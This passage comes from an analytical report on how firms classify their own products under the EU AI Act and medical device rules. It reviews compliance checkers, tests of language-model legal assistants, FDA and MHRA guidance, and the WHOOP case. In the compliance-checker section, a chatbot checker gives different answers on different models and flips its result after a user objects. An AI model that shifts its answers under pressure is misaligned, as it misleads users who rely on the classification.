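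The tree did change how long people took. Seven of the eight participants who did not know the Act were faster with the tree, and all eight who knew the Act were slower, apparently because they had been classifying by intuition. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) report from interviews in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, a longer article on the experiment, that the tree let participants justify decisions they had made intuitively. This would help a firm that has to write down its reasoning, but not if its intuition was wrong.

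### Where staff at a large company got stuck

Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, had people classify their own AI projects, which is closer to what the Act requires. They built their tree of questions into a web tool and tested it on employees of a multinational with more than 100,000 staff. In the first round, 11 employees used it to classify a real project while at least two researchers watched their shared screens. In the second, 67 employees used it alone while the software logged their clicks, then filled in a questionnaire.

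Schnitzer and colleagues tested the tool with 78 practitioners but did not score their answers. They saw some people misclassify their systems in the first round but do not say how many, and they did not compare the 67 later results with an expert's. They measured confidence and difficulty instead. Ten of the first 11 employees answered follow-up questions, and half of those ten felt confident using the tool without help. Without scores, it is unclear whether the confident half classified more accurately than the other half.

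The study is most useful for showing where people went wrong. Some could not tell whether their product met the definition of an AI system. Others had trouble with "safety component", partly because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law defined it differently. An engineer experienced in machinery law could apply the familiar definition and get the wrong class without noticing. The Digital Omnibus has since rewritten the AI Act's definition and largely moved machinery out of the Act, which should prevent this mistake. Engineers who work under other product laws may still apply those laws' definitions when classifying under the AI Act.

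Participants had the most trouble with the question of whether the system, or the product it belongs to, falls under one of 20 other EU laws and needs an outside assessment under that law. In the second round, 21 of the 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one. To answer it, a person has to know what each relevant law covers and when it requires an outside assessment. For example, one of the 11 projects in the first round was software that detects fights in a train's security camera footage, and its developers would need to know some rail law to answer.

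Several people also judged their system against the list of banned practices by how somebody could misuse it instead of what it was for, and some concluded that a lawful product was illegal. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of the bans, which describe actions and their results, while the high-risk rules describe kinds of system. The question has become harder since the study, because developers do have to consider misuse under the new ban on non-consensual sexual images, which can cover ordinary image generators.

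Participants mostly wanted definitions and worked examples, and links to the text of the law helped them least. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire they rated having an expert available more highly than anything else. Small firms rarely have an expert, but they now have the many examples in the Commission's draft guidelines, which are close to the official catalogue of classified examples that Schnitzer and colleagues recommended.

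Most of the 11 projects in the first round concerned factories, buildings, office work or infrastructure, where product law matters more than the list of sensitive uses. None was a hiring tool. Developers of hiring or credit software would probably have trouble with different questions, such as whether their tool evaluates people.

### Twelve compliance checkers

"Compliance checkers" are web pages that promise to work out which duties under the Act apply to the user. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 of them, inspected them in September 2025 and chose 12 that were free and fairly popular. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two were technical tools that analyse a model's documentation or test results. Companies ran six of the 12 and the European Commission ran one. The best known is probably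 the Future of Life Institute's checker on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The institute, a non-profit, also offers it as a printable flowchart, *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025), which organisations are meant to complete once for every AI system they use.

Tao and colleagues invented six products, one for each main outcome under the Act, including a CV-screening tool, a spam filter and an emotion recognition system for workplaces. They entered each product into the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. They had written the products' fact sheets themselves and knew the law, so the reports show what the questionnaires produce for a careful user. They did not count how many of the 48 gave the right class, because they thought the correct answer could depend on details missing from the fact sheets.

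None of the 12 tools had a visible check on what users entered. A person who misunderstood "biometric identification" would go down the wrong branch without a warning, and a person who gave two contradictory answers would still get a result. Someone with a 95% chance of answering each of 11 questions correctly would get all 11 right only 57% of the time, if the errors were independent (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). Many single errors would not change the class, so the final result would be right more often than that.

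Some questions pushed users into a false answer. In the TÜV Risk Navigator, selecting "real-time biometric identification" immediately produced the result that the system was banned. The Act bans this technology only for law enforcement use in public places, with exceptions. A company with a lawful private system could continue only by ticking "none of the practices mentioned", which was also inaccurate. The company TRAIL avoided this problem in its checker by mentioning public places and law enforcement in the question.

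Five of the eight questionnaires asked for the user's role, but only four of the eight included it in their reports. The role matters for a tool like the Leeds firm's because the firm and the agency that uses the tool have different duties, and a report with only the label "high-risk" could apply to either. Only two of the eight questionnaires covered the article on registration, so a firm that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption could get a correct result from one of the other six and still miss its duty to register.

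Tao and colleagues also counted sentences that contained words such as "may" or "likely". On average, 65% of the sentences in a report did, compared with roughly 13% to 23% in collections of mainly scientific text that linguists had annotated. Those texts serve a different purpose, and some caution is right in legal advice. But the reports were apparently vaguer where developers had less to worry about. Such words appeared in 73% of sentences in the reports on the spam filter, which has almost no duties, and in 49% of sentences in the reports on the CV tool.

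The two chatbots had a different weakness, which was that they could change their answers about the same product. One was a customised version of ChatGPT that a member of the public had built. Tao and colleagues gave it the same system description and prompt on two underlying models. It wrongly classified the system as banned on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk on GPT-5. Users of such a tool may not know which model it is running on a given day. In another conversation, a checker classified a system as banned, then changed the result to high-risk after the user objected. The objection was correct, but one exchange cannot show whether the tool would also have given way to an incorrect one.

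### How an honest error and a deliberate one look the same

Suppose two founders sell the same product, which stores CVs and puts the most relevant ones at the top. Both use an online tool to classify it, and reach a question about whether it evaluates job applicants. The first thinks that evaluating means giving a mark, and ticks "no". The second knows that ranking applicants is a form of evaluation, but wants fewer obligations and also ticks "no". The tool produces the same report for both, so an authority that later receives either report can't tell from it why the founder ticked "no".

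The problem is that the yes-or-no question combines a fact, what the software shows recruiters, with a legal conclusion, whether that counts as evaluating people, and the tool records only the conclusion. If it asked in what order the CVs appear and what decides that order, the first founder would describe the ranking and the tool could classify the software correctly. The second founder would have to describe the product falsely, which an inspector could discover by opening it. Questions about facts would therefore correct some honest errors and make deliberate ones riskier.

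People who make honest errors can also be confident. The model owner in the study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues who mistook the Commission's 10²³ figure for a threshold in the Act would probably answer a question about general-purpose models without hesitating. A "not sure" option would not help in that case.

Users can also go back and change an answer, either to learn which fact affects the result or to find an answer that removes their duties. Tao and colleagues recommend that checkers record the facts, assumptions and path behind a result in a file that others can replay. If the file included abandoned attempts, it would help distinguish honest users from strategic ones, although a firm with something to hide would presumably choose a tool that kept no such record.

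### The Commission's checker and Service Desk

The Act requires the EU's AI Office to run an information platform from August 2026. The office opened it early, in October 2025, according to *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, a summary by the law firm RPC. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* describes the main parts: a compliance checker, a browsable version of the Act, and a form for sending questions to the Service Desk, a team of experts who work with the AI Office. The platform started in English, French and German, and the Commission planned to offer all 24 official EU languages in early 2026.

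The European Commission labels its *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* a beta version and invites users to send feedback. The results are only indicative. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the tool as a way to make an initial assessment from the information a user provides, so it depends on users' answers as much as the private checkers do. The Commission does not seem to have published how many people use the checker or how many questions the Service Desk has answered, which makes it hard to say whether small firms have found either of them.

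In the study by Tao and colleagues, the Commission's checker was one of the three strongest overall. It was one of only three questionnaires that offered examples and one of two tools that covered registration, and its reports stated the user's role. But the reports did not explain the legal reasons for a result and were more hedged than most, with a cautious word in 83% of sentences on average. In the report on emotion recognition at work, which the Act bans, every sentence contained one. The Commission has a reason to be careful, because a firm might later rely on an official tool's answer in a dispute with a national authority. But users may find a cautious answer from the Commission no easier to act on than one from a software company.

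Firms may mistake an unofficial compliance checker for the official one. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models and legal compliance, refers to the "official EU AI Act Compliance Checker" but links to the Future of Life Institute's. If researchers who work on the Act can make this mistake, a founder who is short of time probably will too.

### Language models as advisers

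Many founders will skip the checkers and ask a general chatbot. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher and Elliott, 2026) tested 23 chatbot models released since 2023 and found that newer models increasingly do work that American courts reserve for lawyers, and less often recommend a lawyer when the stakes are high. A founder who asks about the AI Act today is therefore more likely to get a direct answer than a referral, so the quality of that answer matters more.

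The best AI assistants now answer questions about the text of the Act well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five assistants built for regulatory work and three general systems on 110 questions, with a checklist for each answer. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 with ordinary web search met every item on the checklist for 89% of the questions. The two best specialist assistants were hardly more correct, at 89% and 90%, and the other three scored between 63% and 81%. Those two won the overall ranking, which also counted short answers, precise references and speed.

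Another language model judged the tone of the answers professional and clear in 99.2% of cases, including those of the worst system. A founder without legal training therefore could not tell from the tone which assistant was right 63% of the time and which was right 90%.

The systems most often failed questions about what counts as high-risk, partly because of the checklist used to mark them. One question was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The checklist required a clear "no". Eight systems each answered the question twice, and a language model marked each of the 16 answers three times. It gave a fail in 45 of the 48 judgments, typically because the answer was "not necessarily". A similar question about detecting patterns in decisions got 43 fails. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may reflect the annotator's preference.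 "Not necessarily" is the better answer, because such a system is still high-risk if it profiles people.

Other failures were real. In one question, a contractor licenses an AI system, retrains it on local data and uses it under its own brand to run a gas supply. In 39 of 48 judgments, the answer did not direct the contractor to both the provider's and the deployer's duties.

In a harder version of the test, the user replied to each answer that it might contain hallucinations, then asked the question again. This lowered the best systems' scores by up to about four percentage points, and some of the weaker systems improved. The result is encouraging, given that the checker described earlier changed its result when the user objected. However, the objection in this test was the same every time and did not argue for any particular answer, whereas a founder who wants a lighter class would give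 reasons and might keep giving them.

The consultancy regenold ran and paid for the test. The test's answers follow the law as of 1 May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus. One question asks about high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have since moved that date, so a tested system that applies the new one could lose marks.

Answering questions about the Act is easier than putting a product in the right class. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small model from the French company Mistral, which could look up the Act's text, classified 339 invented products. It scored 0.87 out of 1 for banned systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. But it recognised only 29% of the 99 minimal-risk products, and put most of the rest in the class with transparency duties. A firm that followed the model's advice would more often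 take on unnecessary duties than miss required ones. The researchers present the result as a demonstration of their data, and larger models would probably do better.

The good scores may also be too high. A language model wrote the 339 descriptions from the text of the Act and was told to make each banned product clearly break the rules. One of them is a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers without their conscious awareness, which is nearly the wording of the ban and not how real companies describe their products. The answers also contain a legal error, because Davvetas and colleagues based the class with transparency duties partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems.

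Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, RTR, offers the public a chatbot that runs on an earlier model from the same Mistral series. The chatbot's legal documentation, *AI Act Chatbot*, describes its answers as initial help with no legal consequences.

Some tests are circular. No court had yet decided a case under the AI Act, so *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), a collection of legal test cases, used GPT-4o to write a story for each possible combination of answers in a compliance checker, and treated the checker's result as correct. Li and colleagues then used 600 of these cases to test their method, which has a language model answer the questions of what is apparently the same checker. A high score shows that the model can recover the answers from which GPT-4o wrote the story. If the checker is wrong about the law, the model will score well for reaching the same wrong result.

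*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can judge the compliance of systems already known to be high-risk. It compares ten models with legal experts on 120 invented extracts from technical documents. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' typical score, on a five-point scale, in all but seven extracts. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the experts in 54% of extracts and stricter in only 2%. Because every system in the test is high-risk by design, the results don't show whether models classify systems correctly. A model that is lenient about compliance might also be lenient about scope, but nobody seems to have tested this.

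Li and colleagues also looked for missing information by letting the model answer "not sure" or "none of the above". By this measure, nearly every test case lacked some fact that could change the result. That share is probably too high, because "none of the above" is sometimes the correct answer. But the same problem applies to any founder who types a two-line description into a chatbot. Someone who asks whether "a tool that organises CVs" is high-risk has not said whether it ranks them, and the class depends on that. A good lawyer would ask for the missing fact, but the language models in all of these tests had to work with the description or question they received and could not ask the developer.

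## Medical software: when the developer's stated purpose decides

A two-line product description can lead a chatbot to give the wrong answer about the AI Act. In medical device law, the description is part of the legal test, because regulators decide whether software is a device largely by what its maker offers it for. They have applied this test to apps for more than a decade, so the record of what happens when developers' own descriptions help determine their legal duties is longer here than under the AI Act.

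### How software becomes a device in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. As under the AI Act, authorities look for that intention in the instructions and sales material. They also check the clinical evaluation, the maker's own review of the evidence that the product works.

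The main guidance for software comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national representatives that the Commission chairs. It dates from 2019, and the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revision in June 2025. A late working draft of that revision, the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), takes developers through five questions:

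1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it control one?
3. Does it do more with data than store, send, compress or simply search it?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose?

Software that controls a device goes through the process along with that device. Other software counts as a device itself only if the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 are all yes. Invoicing, staff planning and fitness apps don't count, and neither do medical atlases or treatment pathways written for patients in general. The law doesn't cover software that looks up records in a library, but it may cover a search tool that interprets ordinary language if the tool helps to achieve a medical purpose.

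The MDCG also says that the risk of harm to patients is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a medical device. Risk matters only later, when the maker assigns the device a class. A hospital messaging system that loses an urgent message could kill somebody, but the system is not a device because messaging is on the MDCG's list of non-medical purposes. An app that helps children with dyslexia recognise words faster is a device because its purpose is medical.

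The Regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is also class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I.

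For a small firm, the step from class I to class IIa matters most, because the firm can no longer simply declare its own compliance and needs a notified body's review. In the MDCG's view, the first part of Rule 11 covers nearly all medical software, because such software works by informing decisions, so very little remains in class I. The draft's two examples of class I software are an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking and an app that estimates fertile days for users who want to conceive.

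Software for contraception is class IIb, even if it uses the same calculation as the fertility app. The higher class makes sense, because wrongly labelling a day "infertile" has much worse consequences for a couple trying to avoid a pregnancy than for one trying to conceive. But users can still download the class I app and use it for contraception.

The class also matters under the AI Act, whose high-risk test for regulated products depends on whether the product needs outside assessment. A developer that decides its AI-based medical app is class I, and so needs no such assessment, has also decided that the app is not high-risk by this route.

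### How US law lets software out

US law similarly defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In December 2016 Congress excluded five kinds of software from this definition. A presentation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists them as software for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, transferring and displaying data, and some decision support for clinicians.

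Decision support has the most detailed conditions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it is outside the definition only if it meets all four of these:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional
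- it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it

Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, the FDA reasons, because nobody would have time to check.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Software that gives a clinician one answer instead of several options still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one answer is clinically appropriate. This policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, weight and smoking history, but not one that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not explained when a decision becomes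 "time critical".

This exclusion doesn't cover apps for patients, however simple. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers as a device, though two policies reduce the effect.

Some software may be a medical device but pose so little risk that the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. The agency's public list gives 19 examples, including medication reminders and apps that motivate people to do their physiotherapy.

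The second covers low-risk "general wellness" products, which help with things such as sleep, fitness and stress. These products may mention a chronic disease, but the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) restricts the wording. An app that tracks sleep and exercise may say that this "may help living well with anxiety", but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder takes it outside the policy. One of the questions in the guidance is whether the maker has used "may help living well with" or "may help to reduce the risk of".

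These FDA policies give developers less certainty than an exclusion by Congress. Excluded software is not a device, but software covered by a policy may still be one, and the FDA could change the policy without any new law.

### One symptom checker in three places

Suppose a startup of five people in Lyon makes an app for the public. Users answer questions about their symptoms. The app lists five possible conditions, the most likely first, and recommends staying at home, seeing a doctor or going to hospital. On its website, the startup promises to help people "find out what is behind your symptoms".

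The app is clearly a device under the MDCG's questions, because it interprets one person's answers and the website offers something close to a diagnosis. Its class is less clear, though it is at least IIa on the MDCG's reading of Rule 11. The MDCG adapts a table from an international forum of regulators that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the information. If the app covers only colds and hay fever, it is class IIa. For a critical condition such as a heart attack, software that diagnoses is class III, software that "drives" clinical management is IIb, and software that only informs it is IIa. The startup's choice among those three verbs could decide how much a notified body has to check.

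Some advisers would put the app in class I. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, argues that diagnosis is usually a physician's job. As a rule of thumb, it puts software in class I if only patients use it and it does not monitor bodily processes, though it warns of exceptions. This is hard to reconcile with the MDCG's view that Rule 11 covers nearly all medical software, including software for lay users. Neither view is binding. Until the Court of Justice settles the question, a founder in Lyon can find respectable support both for declaring the app compliant without outside review and for paying a notified body to review it.

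Great Britain left the EU before Rule 11 took effect, and its regulator for medicines and devices, the MHRA, sets out a different test. Under the MHRA's *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, an app counts as a device if it indicates how likely each matching condition is. It probably doesn't if it lists every matching condition in alphabetical order or only directs people to suitable care. A symptom checker that is a device is in class I, or in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis".

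In the US the app is a device because it makes recommendations to patients. But the FDA has a list of software for which it doesn't enforce its device rules, and the list includes two kinds of symptom checker. One uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to give possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional, and the other uses a questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility. The Lyon app does both, so the startup could probably sell it in the US without asking the FDA for anything.

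| What the app does | EU | Great Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks conditions by likelihood | Device, class IIa or higher on the MDCG's reading | Device, class I, or IIa if it allows direct diagnosis | Probably a device that the FDA leaves alone |
| Lists matching conditions alphabetically | Depends on the stated purpose | Unlikely to be a device | Probably a device that the FDA leaves alone |
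| Only says where to seek care | Depends on the stated purpose | Unlikely to be a device | Probably a device that the FDA leaves alone |
| Ranks conditions from a photo of a rash | Device, class IIa or higher on the MDCG's reading | Device, class I, or IIa if it allows direct diagnosis | Device, and unlike the examples on the FDA's list |

Replacing the questionnaire with a language model that chats about symptoms would make the US answer less certain. The FDA says its list is not exhaustive, so a chatbot could qualify for the same treatment, but nothing on the list describes one.

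### Adding "not medical advice"

Now the startup adds a line to the app's first screen: "This app does not give medical advice." An EU authority would consider that line when working out the app's intended purpose, but it would also consider the website's promise, and the app still ranks diseases for a particular person. The MDCG wants the statement of intended purpose to describe every function that serves a medical purpose, so an authority that follows it would presumably give one contrary sentence little weight.

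A product can also be a medical device while its developer denies that its output is a diagnosis. Symptoma's *Medical Device*, a page for users of its digital health assistant, states that the assistant's output is not a diagnosis and must never replace one. The page also excludes certain users and situations, including under-18s, pregnancy and signs of a heart attack or stroke. These exclusions can have a legal effect that a general denial lacks, because a product's class depends partly on the conditions it is meant for. They are less effective at protecting people, since someone with chest pain may well open the app without reading them.

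US law looks beyond the developer's stated purpose. The federal rule in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the label, which regulators can infer from the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which it is sold. A 2021 amendment added the wording on design. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), from the law firm Sidley, lists other evidence, including internal company documents, directions to sales staff and claims that the company never made public. A founder's email calling the Lyon app "a doctor in your pocket" could be evidence against the statement on its first screen.

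A disclaimer can still help when everything else about the product is consistent with it. The FDA's wellness policy gives the example of a wearable for elite athletes that measures lactate and haemoglobin. It qualifies as a wellness product partly because the maker labels it for exercise only and disclaims any diagnostic use. It must also show validated values and not penetrate the skin. In another example, a maker tells people with diabetes not to use its glucose sensor. The FDA accepts that this is a wellness claim, but the sensor still falls outside the policy because it uses tiny needles.

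### WHOOP's blood pressure estimates

In May 2025 the fitness company WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights, a feature of its wearable band. The consultancy The FDA Group explains in its *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* that users first entered a reading from an ordinary cuff, and the band then estimated their blood pressure each day from overnight sensor data. WHOOP stated in a bold disclaimer that the feature was not a medical device and could not diagnose or manage medical conditions.

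FDA officials met WHOOP twice that month. The company argued that its blood pressure feature encouraged a healthy lifestyle and so fell under one of the 2016 exclusions. The FDA rejected this argument in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July. It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, however the seller describes it. It had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention those conditions. It also cited the feature's coloured gauge, which marked a target range, and the website's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA concluded that the disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and said it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

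The FDA also wrote in the letter that it would not have considered the feature low-risk, even if its purpose had made it a wellness product. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needs treatment.

WHOOP accused the FDA of "overstepping its authority", according to Newsio's *Whoop says FDA is ‘overstepping its authority’* (2025), and Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that the company would not disable its blood pressure feature. WHOOP certainly knew about the rules. It is harder to say whether it was mistaken or strategic, because it argued its reading openly to the FDA, which later adopted part of it.

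In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness policy so that a non-invasive product may now show blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose if the maker intends the readings only for wellness. One of its examples, a wrist-worn band that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, is very close to WHOOP's product. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the change as a departure from the position in the FDA's warning letter to WHOOP. Under the policy, the values must be validated, and the maker must not mention specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, prompt particular medical action, or describe the product as medical grade. Bloomberg Law had reported that the "MG" in the name of WHOOP's band stood for "medical grade".

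The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, along with the new policy, and says the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. It doesn't list the changes or say that the feature is not a device. It also leaves unanswered the question the two sides had argued over, whether an estimate of blood pressure is a device by its nature, and any later modification could raise the question again. *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* (2026), in the trade publication SGB Media, repeated the company's statement that it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members. Validation is now a condition of the policy, but the maker can do it itself.

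Under the policy, a wellness band that stays outside the device rules can suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it cannot name a condition, call the reading abnormal or give continuing alerts to manage a disease. Makers of these bands therefore give less information to users with worrying readings, who most need a clear warning.

### NHS England and AI note-taking tools

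AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, record and transcribe conversations between clinicians and patients, and often write a summary for the medical record. In a letter on 9 June 2025, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned that a number of non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice". He also wrote that many suppliers approaching NHS organisations had not met basic governance standards (letter quoted in Newsio, 2025, from a Sky News report).

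NHS England treated transcribing and summarising differently. A tool that summarises consultations needed at least class I status with the MHRA, according to Surrey and Sussex LMCs, which represent local GPs. The distinction makes some sense, because a transcript is close to word processing, while a summary leaves things out and another doctor may later rely on it. Under this rule, a developer could turn a transcription tool into a medical device by adding a summarise button, much as the Leeds firm could make a CV database high-risk by adding a score.

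Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), which summarises a report in the Health Service Journal, quotes NHS England's warning that liability for non-compliant tools would lie with the local trust, GP practice or individual clinicians. According to an article on the industry news site PharmiWeb, the requirements surprised many companies, particularly startups, and suppliers then moved quickly to register their products as class I devices. If so, these developers were largely unaware of their obligations until a large customer told them.

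Quick registration is a limited remedy because class I manufacturers certify themselves. Registration shows that a firm has classified its product, but nobody outside the firm has checked the classification. Buyers do get a name on a public register and a supplier that has to keep technical documentation. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* used that register in November 2025 as part of a two-week search for AI scribes on sale to UK clinicians, and recorded each product's features and its maker's claims about data protection and MHRA registration. Confirming that class I is the right class for a scribe would require examining the product.

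Full guidance followed more than a year later. In July 2026 the MHRA, working with NHS England, explained how existing device rules apply to scribes (National Health Executive, *MHRA and NHS England clarify rules for AI clinical scribes*). NHS England told hospital trusts about the guidance in a letter on 29 July, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It also launched a national registry of scribe suppliers, which the law firm Bird & Bird describes as self-certified in *Ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026). To join, suppliers have to complete the NHS's assessment for digital products and register with the MHRA "where applicable", so they still have to decide whether their scribes are devices.

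### Complaints about Rule 11, and a proposal to relax it

In Europe, developers and their advisers complain mostly about Rule 11, because software that moves up from class I needs a notified body, which adds fees and waiting time. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, calls the rule heavily criticised and says that as written it leaves virtually no medical software in class I. The Johner Institute thinks it could further undermine Europe's capacity to innovate. The consultancy OpenRegulatory described the position of class I software as "a mess" in 2020 to 2022 and said after the 2025 revision that it still was. Other consultants had welcomed a new class I example in that revision as a major clarification. All of these firms make their money from device makers, so they are a good source on what clients complain about but less reliable on whether the rule is too strict.

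On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to change it. According to Gleiss Lutz, software that diagnoses, monitors or treats would generally be class I under the proposal. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to match software's class to its clinical risk and stop unnecessary moves into higher classes. The European Parliament's health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the original text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

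The strongest warnings come from the testing industry. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, welcomes progress on the reform but says the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members would lose work if there were fewer checks, but the effect it describes is real. The Lyon startup would probably move from class IIa to class I and could then sell its app without anyone's approval. The app would also avoid the AI Act's high-risk class for regulated products, unless lawmakers changed that test too. They may, since the proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

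Reviewing a hay fever app is probably a waste of a notified body's time. But a rule that software is "generally" class I has exceptions, and the developer would be the first to decide whether one applied. It would also have more reason than before to say that its product only provides information.

In the US, critics objected to how far the FDA's oversight reached, and in 2026 the agency partly accepted their criticism. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that Commissioner Makary presented the January revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also note that the FDA issued both documents without first seeking public comment, unusual for changes of that size. Outside experts had no formal chance to object before the new reading of the law took effect.

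### What the guidance has settled

The FDA's *Mobile Medical Applications* (2013) sorted apps into those that are not devices, those that may be devices but that the agency would not regulate, and a smaller group that it would. The agency has kept these categories, though it later replaced "mobile application" with "software function", as its *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* explains. It has also published two drafts and three final versions of its decision-support guidance since 2017. The EU has published two editions of its software guidance.

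The obvious cases are now settled, because a developer of billing software, or of a program that finds tumours on scans, can quickly find a matching example. The examples also help with some closer cases. In the US, for instance, a one-off glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a signal, so software that uses it is still a device.

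Developers still largely have to decide for themselves in cases the examples don't cover. Fimea, the Finnish regulator, says that deciding whether software is a device almost always requires a case-by-case assessment, which is the manufacturer's job. The answer can also change while the product stays the same. A developer that read the WHOOP letter in August 2025 and withdrew a blood pressure feature might have been able to keep it five months later.

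The rules are least settled for software that the public uses directly. Covington found nothing about consumer health chatbots or symptom checkers in the 2026 decision-support guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products that lacked regulatory clarity, and says the 2026 wellness update only partly addressed the problem.

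Suppose someone types the same symptoms into the Lyon app and a general chatbot, and both return a ranked list of possible conditions. The app is a medical device in the EU because its maker said what it was for. The chatbot's provider may have offered it for writing, coding and other tasks without mentioning diagnosis. The federal rule allows a US regulator to consider what the provider knows about how people use the chatbot, but the 2026 guidance does not specify whether the FDA would. If the FDA does not consider this evidence, the five people in Lyon have more legal obligations than a company whose chatbot gives the same answer to many more people.

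## Developers who gain by placing themselves outside the rules

Most of the wrong answers described so far came from people who were trying to get it right, but a developer that classifies its own product also knows which answer will cost it more. The five people in Lyon, for example, could perhaps avoid a notified body's fees by describing their symptom app more vaguely.

### When a wrong answer pays

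Suppose a firm cares only about money. It will avoid a duty if complying costs more than the penalty it can expect for not complying:

C > d × r × k × F

Here C is the cost of complying, d is the chance that an authority examines the firm's decision, r is the chance that the authority or a court then rejects it, k is the chance of collecting the fine, and F is the fine.

For C, take the lower end of the estimate that the appliedAI Institute for Europe cites, €216,000 in the first year for a company of 50 people with one high-risk product. The other figures are invented. If an authority examines one firm in 20, rejects half of the readings it examines and always collects a fine of €1 million, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 × €1 million = €25,000. The fine would have to exceed €8.6 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the cost of complying. Many firms of 50 people could not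 pay that, and because a firm can't lose more than it owns, raising the fine beyond that amount doesn't deter it further.

Clearer wording raises r, the share of bad readings the authority rejects. If r rose from 50% to 90%, the expected penalty would still be only €45,000. If the authority examined one firm in four but the wording stayed vague, the expected penalty would be €125,000. With both changes it would be €225,000, and complying would become slightly cheaper than not complying.

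The formula leaves out lost customers, bad publicity and conscience. It also predicts far more cheating than researchers have found, at least among caterers, few of whom, if any, calculated this way when Yapp and Fairman studied them. It is a guide to which firms are tempted to cheat and how strongly.

### Kagan and Scholz's three types of firm

In 1984, the American political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz set out the division that Yapp and Fairman later used. Kagan and Scholz's "amoral calculator" breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Frequent inspections and prompt fines work on such a firm because they raise d and F.

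A "political citizen" usually obeys the law but breaks rules it thinks are arbitrary or unreasonable. An inspector will get more compliance from this firm by explaining the reason for a rule, and sometimes by giving way where the rule makes no sense. In an "organisationally incompetent" firm, nobody knows the rules or makes sure the staff follow them, so the firm needs teaching more than punishment.

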